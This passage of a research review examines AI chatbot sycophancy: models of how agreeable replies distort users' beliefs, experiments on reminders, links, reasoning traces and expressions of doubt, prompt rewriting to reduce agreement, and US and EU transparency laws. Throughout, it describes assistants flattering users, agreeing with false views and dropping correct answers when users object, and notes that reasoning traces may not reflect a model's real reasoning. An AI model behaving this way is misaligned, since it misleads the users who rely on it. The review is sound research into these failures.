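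The user could tell the two cases apart by voicing the opposite view. If they claimed that vaccines were safe, the bot would agree 55% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. A user who never tried this, and who began with no opinion about vaccines or π, would end up about 60% sure of whatever they kept saying. For any π above 1/3, this would happen whether they were right or wrong. They would avoid false certainty but learn almost nothing about vaccines, even from a long conversation.

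### Evidence that never arrives

Batista and Griffiths describe the same problem in terms of sampling. A user tells a chatbot their current guess, and the chatbot draws examples as if the guess were true. The user, unaware of this, treats the examples as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such users does not change. If users initially give the right answer a 10% chance on average, the average is still 10% after any number of examples. But each user tends to become more confident in one answer, which is usually wrong.

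Their number task, where the hidden rule was "any three even numbers", shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose a user guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If all the numbers lie between 1 and 100 (a range chosen for illustration), 48 sequences fit the guess and 125,000 fit the real rule. A user who thinks the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule should treat 8, 10, 12 as evidence of about 2,600 to 1 for their guess. A user who knows the chatbot picked a sequence to match the guess should treat it as no evidence, because they would have seen such a sequence under either rule.

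A user who knows about sycophancy avoids a serious mistake but still does not know the rule. To find it, they need to see a sequence that contradicts their guess, and knowing about sycophancy does not give them one. In the experiment, people who saw random even numbers found the rule about five times as often as those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random group, as people saw their guesses fail, and rose by 5.4 points in the GPT-5.1 group.

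In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose chatbot was instructed to confirm guesses. But random examples would still have done much better even if all of the dropouts had failed to find the rule. Reversing the sycophancy, by instructing the chatbot to contradict people's guesses, helped 14.1% of them find the rule, about half the rate for random examples. Nobody in the experiment received a warning, so it doesn't show whether real people would hold back their confidence as the informed user does.

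Missing evidence also affects the people a user talks to afterwards. Konigsberg extended the model so that the user then discusses the question with a friend, who takes the user's word at face value. At π = 0.8, friends of naive users ended up 9.8 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the bot had been impartial, and friends of informed users ended up 9.4 points less confident. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but still spread a bias, which others find harder to notice because it sounds moderate.

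A less alarming explanation for the averages is that, at high values of π, neither naive nor informed users as a group learn much about the truth, so neither group has much to pass on. Nearly half of naive users become certain of the falsehood and most of the others become certain of the truth, while informed users mostly stay unsure. An informed user's friend mainly misses evidence that an impartial bot would have supplied, which is a real loss but not the same as becoming deluded.

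### Users outside the model

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, but this limit applies only to people who can consult only the chatbot. The simulated user cannot look anything up, ask a doctor or start a fresh conversation. An ordinary person who does one of these things may end up closer to the truth than an ideal reasoner who cannot.

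*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds other people to a related model. In its simulated social networks, a few well-connected people who learn the truth can free everyone else from a shared delusion. But friends who have been using similar chatbots can make matters worse, since the model assumes that people drift towards the views of those around them.

The simulated user also cannot end the conversation. The limit of 1 in 99 holds no matter when the conversation ends, but only for a user who reasons perfectly. Real people may leave as soon as they hear what they hoped to hear, before an objection arises. They may also act when they are most certain, which is why Chandra and colleagues count everyone who ever reaches 99% certainty, including those whom later replies would have corrected.

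Real chatbots are also more complicated than the simulated one, which reacts only to the latest opinion and draws new facts each time. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. They found that users and chatbots influenced each other, and that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly shaped its later ones, which tended to keep delusions going over long stretches of conversation. A user who treats each message as new evidence will count the same evidence many times.

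Some kinds of sycophancy may be easier to correct for. In a model by Conlon and Schwardmann, users who expect a certain amount of sycophancy can work out the information behind the advice, so the amount doesn't affect their choices. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is as useful as an accurate one if its owner knows this. This would explain why the baseline chatbot in their experiment narrowed the gap between opposing groups more among people who used AI at least weekly (by 0.26 standard deviations) than among the rest (by 0.10). But users can correct for sycophancy this way only if the chatbot slants its advice by a predictable amount, and they can't recover a fact that the chatbot replaced with something made up.

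Companies may also respond to how users behave, whereas Chandra and colleagues' model keeps π fixed. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best with an assistant that is sycophantic at least some of the time. Teaching users to check expected answers too would weaken the incentive for sycophancy, but no pattern of checking makes truthful answers optimal in this model. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company does best with an assistant that exaggerates away from what they believe.

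The most important difference may be that real people do not know how much to discount a bot's agreement. Suppose a bot has π = 0.5, and a user with no initial opinion repeats a false view for 100 rounds. If the user knows the true value of π, the occasional disagreements gradually outweigh the agreement, and the user typically ends up only about 6% sure of the falsehood. A user who believes that π is 0.2 treats each agreeing reply as 1.31 to 1 evidence for the view instead of 1.14 to 1, and typically ends up more than 99% sure. Both users know that the bot is sycophantic, and both reason flawlessly from what they believe. A notice that an assistant "may" agree with people who are wrong would be true in both cases, but neither user could learn the value of π from it.

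## Which interface designs help people catch wrong answers?

A user who knows that an assistant can be sycophantic still has to decide how much to believe each reply. Designers can offer help at that moment, such as a reminder below the answer, links to evidence or wording that expresses uncertainty. They can also change the reply itself so that it contains fewer errors. Several experiments on the first kind of help recorded results for right and wrong answers separately, so they can show whether people became more selective or just more doubtful overall.

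The strongest evidence is for links to accurate sources, which led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But none of the experiments with an answer key tested sycophancy. The researchers prepared the assistant's answers in advance, so the answers could not change to match a user's opinion. Errors that repeat a user's own belief are probably harder to catch than the errors in these experiments.

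### A reminder, highlighted words and a missing answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three designs in one experiment with 400 American crowdworkers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, read advice the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers aimed to give good and bad advice equally often.

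One group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder at the end that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group read an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

The table covers the LSAT questions and leaves out cases in which a participant's first answer already matched the advice.

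| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three designs reduced over-reliance. People also seem to have followed less good advice with the highlighting and the missing answer, although neither drop was significant. Only the reminder moved both rates in the right direction, and Bo and colleagues report that it significantly improved the ratio between them (p = .04).

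This success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The tests appear to be one-sided, because a comparison between two identical rates of 80% has p = .5 instead of 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value from .04 to .08. With three designs and several measures, one result at that level could easily be due to chance. The reminders in the database tutor's replies, described earlier, also showed a possible benefit that was not statistically significant.

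The reminder had little advantage with the jars. If we count people as following the advice when they moved more than halfway towards it, discrimination was 19 points with plain advice, 21 with the reminder and 22 with highlighting. It fell to zero when participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They then followed only 45% of the good advice, compared with 80% in the plain group, apparently because many decided that the answer wasn't worth the effort of calculating it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on the question.

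Participants found all three designs less helpful than plain advice. The highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and made people feel less confident. It may be especially bad at exposing sycophancy, because it reflects the probability the model assigned to each word, not whether the statement is true. Training that rewards agreement makes agreeing words more probable, so a flattering reply could in principle have almost no highlighting.

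### Answering before seeing the advice

Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. Bo and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this helps, because every group did it. They had participants answer first to keep them engaged in the task, and they note that this is itself a form of "cognitive forcing", an interface feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Answering first clearly wasn't enough on its own, since people in the plain group still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer.

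Answering before seeing the advice also takes time, and it helps least on questions people struggle to answer alone. Participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone, compared with 20% for guessing, and 46.1% right after seeing GPT-4o's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had it. Their confidence on these questions rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected advice than after they had decided correctly. Someone who has written down an answer may also feel obliged to defend it against good advice.

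If an app asks users to answer first and then sends their answer to the assistant, sycophancy may lead the assistant to agree with it. Designers should therefore keep the user's answer out of the conversation. A match between the two answers is some evidence that both are right, but much weaker evidence if the assistant has already read the user's answer.

### Links that people can check

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which gave the right answer half the time. Some of its answers came alone, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, or both.

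| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible than the true ones. Adding links to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The two effects differed significantly (p = .002), so this is firmer evidence of selective doubt than the LSAT reminder result.

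When answers included links, people took about 11 seconds longer if Theta was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong, perhaps because they had to resolve a conflict between the link and the answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no links. When people opened a link, they still accepted most wrong answers, but they rejected 37.0% of them, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links and 19.5% when there were none. Opening links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may open more of them.

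The best combination depends on how accurate the assistant is. The following estimates assume that people accept answers at the rates in the table whatever the assistant's overall accuracy, though they would probably adjust to a better one. Links alone would produce more correct final answers than links with an explanation only if the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people would end up with 74% correct using both, 72% with explanations alone, 69% with links alone and 63% with bare answers. They would get 90% by accepting everything.

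The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and generally accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how citations affect trust, including when they are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the relevant citations with ones from other people's questions.

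Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust, and that one citation raised it as much as five. According to the paper's abstract, this "held true even when the citations were random", but people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citation (7.55 against 7.73). But people rarely checked. They moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. The experiment measured trust, not whether people accepted the answers, so it doesn't show whether useless citations lead people to accept more errors.

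A sycophantic assistant could also cite accurate pages that support the user's view and omit those that don't. Someone who opened every link would find no errors but could still be misled by a selection of true facts, like the simulated user in the previous section.

Showing more detailed evidence does not necessarily change behaviour either. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. The study's 26 participants reported less trust in the language model when they used PaperTrail than when they used an ordinary interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. The results for sycophancy warnings were similar, although a study this small could easily miss a useful change in reliance.

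### Explanations and reasoning traces

Explanations alone did much less than links to make people selective about which answers they accepted. In the experiment with Theta, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by nearly 5. People rated the justification for bare answers below 3 out of 7 and for explained answers at about 5.5, whether or not the answers were right. When Theta gave no links, explanations reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers. The reduction was almost as large for wrong answers, so explanations discouraged people from asking more even when they needed to.

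An explanation can still expose an error if it contains a visible flaw. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them. But the evidence comes from only three questions, and none of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so we can't tell whether highlighting would also lead people to reject right answers.

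Many newer models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and companies often show users the trace or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether showing either one helps people judge answers they cannot check themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

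| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

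According to the paper's abstract, showing arguments for and against an answer was the only design that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's own figures contradict this, because people who saw the full trace were just as good at telling them apart. The trace led people to accept more right answers, but they accepted almost exactly as many wrong ones as people who saw no explanation. The two-sided arguments also led people to accept fewer wrong answers, which matters more when an error has serious consequences.

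All these differences are uncertain. Each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of each kind. The standard error of a difference in discrimination between two groups is therefore about 10 points, and larger if each person's judgements tend to be similar. Even the gain of nearly 15 points for the two best designs could be due to chance.

Participants' opinions were again unreliable. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, without access to how DeepSeek R1 had worked. Palod and colleagues warn that even a trace may not faithfully reflect the computation behind an answer. A trace may therefore show a user only plausible reasons for an answer, even if the assistant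 was just being agreeable.

People may also check an answer less closely when they agree with it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more also found fewer of the errors. If this holds for sycophancy, explanations will be least useful where a sycophantic assistant does harm, because the user already accepts its conclusion.

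### An assistant that admits doubt

An assistant can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on this, in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half of the time. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, the phrases were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". Participants could also consult any other source.

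People whose search engine expressed doubt in the first person answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people whose search engine never expressed doubt. Accuracy was 67.9% with impersonal wording, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

| Answers that people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| From an engine that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
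| From the first-person group, without the phrase | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| From the first-person group, with the phrase | 89.2% | 48.0% |

The researchers attached the doubtful phrases at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. The phrases appear to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. People in the first-person group reported using their own internet searches for 34.1% of the answers with the phrase and 23.0% of those without it. Those searches could help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which may be why they benefited from unspecific doubt while the Estonian students, who had only a screenshot and a puzzle, did not.

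The first-person wording made people less keen to use the system (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale), but it didn't significantly increase the average time they took. People without any AI still answered slightly more questions correctly (74.2%) than the best group with it.

Showing doubt where the assistant tends to be wrong should work better than showing it at random. The later LSAT experiment came closer to this by basing its highlighting on the model's own probabilities, but it found no clear improvement in how well people told right answers from wrong ones. An important difference is that people in the LSAT experiment, unlike those in the earlier test, could not look anything up.

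### Changing the reply

All of these designs leave the user to catch the error. Developers could instead make the assistant less likely to agree with the user without good reason, which would also help people who never read notices or open links.

In *Ask don't tell*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found a simple way to do this by changing the model's input. They wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements such as "I believe X" or "I am convinced X". They gave the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI judges scored the replies.

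UK AISI's summary *Ask Don't Tell* reports almost no sycophancy in response to questions, and a rate 24 percentage points higher in response to statements. Sycophancy rose as the user sounded more certain, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The team therefore had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering. Either the same model did both steps, or a separate model did the rewriting so that the answering model saw only the question. Both versions reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the version with two models worked best.

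A likely reason is that the question doesn't show how much the user wants a particular answer. An instruction not to be sycophantic leaves that information in the prompt and depends on the model to ignore it.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. It tested both options in every decision so that a model's own preference for one could not affect the result. Stating a preference, such as "I've settled on Luna," before asking whether that option was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. A rewriting tool that added a question but kept the user's stated preference would therefore leave much of the models' tendency to agree with the user in place.

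Sounding less sure doesn't protect users from sycophancy either. In Parikh's study, models agreed about 27 points more often when users ended a statement with "maybe?" than with "right?". This seems to conflict with UK AISI's finding that certainty increases sycophancy, but Parikh counted one-word answers, while UK AISI's judges scored full replies. A tentative question is also easier to answer with yes, because a model can consistently agree both that Luna might be the better name and that Willow might be.

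Rewriting did well in a test on models, but the test did not involve users. The AI judges were also inconsistent, and the choice of judge affected the scores far more than the topic did. Because the test used topics without a clear factual answer, the results can't show whether rewriting preserves agreement with users who are right. Rewriting could also remove signs of distress. Someone who writes "I'm convinced my friends hate me" may want a kind reply as well as a balanced one, but the model would receive only "Do my friends hate me?" UK AISI acknowledges that some validation can be appropriate.

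If rewriting works in practice, it would make a bot's agreement stronger evidence. In the previous section's simulation, an agreeing reply from a bot that was sycophantic half the time was worth only 1.14 to 1 as evidence. If rewriting cut that share to 10%, the same reply would be worth about 1.39 to 1, close to the 1.5 to 1 of an impartial bot. Users who take agreement at face value would then be nearly right.

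The assistant could also offer several perspectives, as some researchers on warning labels recommend. The two-sided arguments on the exam problems were one test of this, and the results suggest a drawback as well as a benefit. People who saw these arguments accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full trace (67.7% against 75.0%), perhaps because an argument against a correct answer can also be persuasive. In the earlier experiment on self-driving cars, people also reacted more critically to chatbots that kept presenting both sides. Neither experiment tested personal quarrels, where users often lack the other side of the story.

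### Tying an explanation of training to one answer

Accurate links have the strongest evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording that expresses doubt can also help when people are able to check the answer, and the reminder may have helped on one of two tasks. Full traces and two-sided arguments are promising but need larger trials. By contrast, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the answer mainly made people accept fewer answers overall, while one-sided explanations mainly made them accept more.

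The more successful designs gave people information about the question at hand, or a reason to look for it. A general account of training does neither. The Estonian lesson on how ChatGPT works made students reject more right answers and did not clearly reduce over-reliance. Links helped with both problems.

An explanation of training might work better if it appeared only when relevant, though none of these experiments tested this. In the earlier rice example, ChatGPT dropped a correct answer because the user sounded doubtful. The app could then display, "The assistant changed its answer after you objected, but you gave no new evidence. Its training may favour agreement. Compare sources for both answers." The first sentence identifies the suspicious reply, the second gives people a reason not to treat the change as confirmation that they were right, and the third offers a way to check. People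 might also take longer to start ignoring an occasional notice than a permanent banner.

Such a notice would have to be fairly accurate. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, the notice must be more than four times as likely to mark a wrong answer as a right one for most marked answers to be wrong. With a less selective notice, users who rejected every marked answer would usually be rejecting a right one. They could still benefit from checking the marked answers, as people did when doubtful phrases were placed at random.

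Researchers could test whether the sentence about training helps by giving some people the notice with it and others the notice without it, and comparing both with an explanation that people read once when they sign up. The user's objection should be correct in some cases, because an assistant should change a wrong answer when a user correctly objects to it. The explanation of training would be worth including if people who read it rejected more of the assistant's unjustified changes and still accepted the justified ones.

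## What do transparency laws require users to be told, and would it help them?

Lawmakers have so far required much simpler notices than one tied to a particular reply. Most laws on the subject require companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, or to publish a summary of the training data. No law in the EU or the United States appears to require a warning about sycophancy or an explanation of what training rewarded. New York will instead ban chatbots from flattering children, starting on 1 January 2027.

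| What people learn | Law or request | Who learns it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the chatbot is an AI | EU AI Act, California's SB 243 | Users who might be misled | In force |
| That answers may be inaccurate | New York bill | Users | Vetoed |
| What data went into training | EU AI Act, California's AB 2013 | Anyone who looks it up | In force |
| How a high-risk system performs | EU AI Act | Organisations that use it | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
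| How to use AI competently | EU AI Act | Staff | In force, possibly in a weaker form |
| What a model is designed to optimise for | EU AI Act | Regulators, on request | In force |
| That outputs may be harmful | Letter from US attorneys general | Users | A request, not a law |

### Telling people that a chatbot is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find this obvious. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act a few days earlier, did not change that date.

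California applies a similar test to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Under SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), an operator must give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, during continuing conversations, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. It must also tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, also requires regular notices, according to an announcement carried by Flack Broadcasting. The law firm ZwillGen lists similar duties in Colorado, Utah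 and Maine.

In the experiments described earlier, AI disclosures did not detectably reduce a chatbot's influence, but nearly all the participants who were asked already knew they were talking to a chatbot. These laws are mainly for people who don't know. In a letter to 13 AI companies, Attorneys General (2025) from 42 US jurisdictions listed the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man, citing a news report that a Meta chatbot had invited him to New York. They also quoted a chatbot that insisted "I'm REAL". Experiments on people who know they are talking to a chatbot cannot show whether a notice would help someone who has been deceived, and no experiment appears to have recruited such people.

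The notices have little to do with sycophancy. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel will usually finish long before the three-hour reminder. They can also know that the adviser is an AI without realizing that it may be taking their side.

### Telling people that answers may be wrong

In 2026, New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a broader bill that would have required every generative AI service to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate". Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul objected that the bill treated all systems alike, including those that produce art or fiction, and might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, although ChatGPT already shows such a notice. X's chatbot, Grok, has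 a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type. One of the bill's sponsors hopes to agree on a compromise with Hochul in 2027.

The closest evidence is on the reminder to verify answers, which may have helped on one of two tasks. That reminder appeared at the end of each piece of advice and gave readers something to do. New York's notice would only have stated a fact, and it could have stayed in the same place on the screen for years.

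Even an effective notice about inaccuracy might not help with sycophancy, because a reply that takes the user's side in a quarrel can mislead without containing anything inaccurate.

### Publishing what went into training

California's AB 2013 has required developers to describe their training data on their websites since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists 12 items the description must cover, including the data's sources, whether the data contains personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training. If the data is labelled, developers must also describe the types of labels.

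The comparisons used in RLHF therefore seem to be covered. To take an invented example, a company might write "Pairs of answers, labelled 'preferred' or 'not preferred' by contractors, collected 2024–2026". Readers would learn that people compared answers, but not what they tended to prefer or how strongly training favoured their choices.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how much such a summary can leave out. If the law had already been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to list users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among its data. But it would not have had to explain that this new signal might weaken the one that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI itself only worked this out after the release.

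California's AB 2013 neither defines a "high-level" summary nor provides a way to enforce compliance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The encyclopedia entry *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* says that Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law as unconstitutionally vague, while OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to comply.

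The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. California's law was meant to help consumers more directly. According to the law firm ECJ, the law's supporters expected that understanding training data better would make consumers more confident in AI and help them choose between models.

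No experiment appears to have tested either kind of summary on users. The closest evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose paragraph about politically slanted training data made people less willing to give up mistaken beliefs. Their participants read it just before a conversation, whereas few users are likely to look for a summary on a company's website. But a journalist or campaigner could pick out one true detail from a summary and present it to many people in the same one-sided way. Greater confidence in an assistant would help only users who currently trust it too little.

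### Informing organisations, staff and regulators

The AI Act requires more detailed information about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the information goes to the organisation using the system. Developers must give an employer, for example, instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and how to interpret its output. They must also design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. This is the closest the Act comes to making calibration a legal aim. An ordinary chatbot does not count as high-risk just because people ask it for advice.

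These duties have not yet taken effect. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Omnibus delayed them by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

Vicente and Matute's medical experiment gives some support for including error rates, but an employer could not tell from one overall figure which recommendations to doubt.

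Article 4 of the Act originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Before the Omnibus became law, the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions reported that the provisional text had softened "ensure" to "take measures to support". An AI literacy duty remains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. The duty covers staff and others who use AI on a company's behalf, not the company's customers. The contrast between the French workshop and the Estonian text suggests that its value will depend on what companies teach.

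The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for", with exceptions for some open-source models. They give this information to the EU's AI Office when it asks, but they don't have to publish it. Nobody has tested how this information affects users.

### Banning flattery towards children

New York's S9051B, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18, including any that generates "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It doesn't require any notice to users, though it is sometimes counted among proposals for warning labels, including by Ibrahim and colleagues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026.

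It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, except those limited to customer service, a narrow research or technical purpose, or a business's internal use. Operators must check that a person in New York is an adult before offering them the prohibited features, and can't simply accept the person's own claim. Adults who refuse an age check should therefore get the less flattering version too.

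The wording became stricter as the bill progressed. The version the New York State Senate first printed in January 2026 banned only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected that nobody could determine objectively when a reply did this. The final text drops the reference to safety and leaves "sycophancy" undefined. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), policy analyst Justine Gluck asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Experts' disagreement about softened feedback and a reassuring tone suggests that courts will find her question hard to answer. A cautious company could make its chatbot less likely to agree with a child who is right, or to praise good work.

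One advantage of a ban is that children don't have to read a notice and know how to apply it. The experiments on agreeable chatbots support changing how assistants behave. But the participants in those experiments, and in the ones on sycophancy warnings, were adults, so there is no direct evidence of how either approach would affect children.

California strengthened its chatbot rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). Developers must also assess risks to children every year and publish the results, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). They must submit to independent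 audits as well, though the audit reports will stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). A committee analysis by the California Legislature also describes notices for users and parents, but the main new protections are product limits and outside checks.

### What the attorneys general asked for

The closest thing to an official demand for sycophancy warnings is the 9 December 2025 letter from the 42 attorneys general. They asked the companies to commit to 16 requests by 16 January 2026. The letter is not a law, but the attorneys general argued that existing laws already require companies to warn users of risks and to avoid selling defective products.

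They asked for warnings about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs" that would stay on the screen where people type. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar banner, which did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence. They also wanted companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. No experiment appears to have tested such a notice. It could work better than a banner because it would concern a conversation the person had, but it might arrive after the person had acted on the advice.

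The attorneys general blamed RLHF, writing that it "is known to encourage model outputs that match user beliefs". Their main sources were the study by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, and the letter predates the 2026 research that found more varied causes. They also defined sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Read literally, this definition would exclude much of the behaviour that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3, where people hadn't ranked most of the pairs of answers used in training. A law based on it could let a company argue that its assistant isn't sycophantic because AI judges, not people, rated its answers.

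Many of the attorneys general's requests closely follow a list that three former US government officials had published a month earlier through Georgetown Law (2025). The officials also proposed that companies audit their training data for "implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery" and publish the findings. The attorneys general left this out, but they did ask companies to publish any changes made to training data and fine-tuning after detecting sycophancy.

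The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), introduced the day after the letter, would require companion chatbots to include a warning. It was sent to a committee. Some state bill may require a specific warning about sycophancy, since legislatures consider so many AI bills, but none appears to have become law.

### What companies publish voluntarily

Companies already publish more about sycophancy than the law requires. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both discourage sycophancy. System cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, sometimes include test results. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model (lower scores are better).

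A behaviour specification describes how a company wants its model to behave, and the model may behave differently. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section on avoiding sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Someone who had read it that April would have had good reason to expect the assistant not to be sycophantic.

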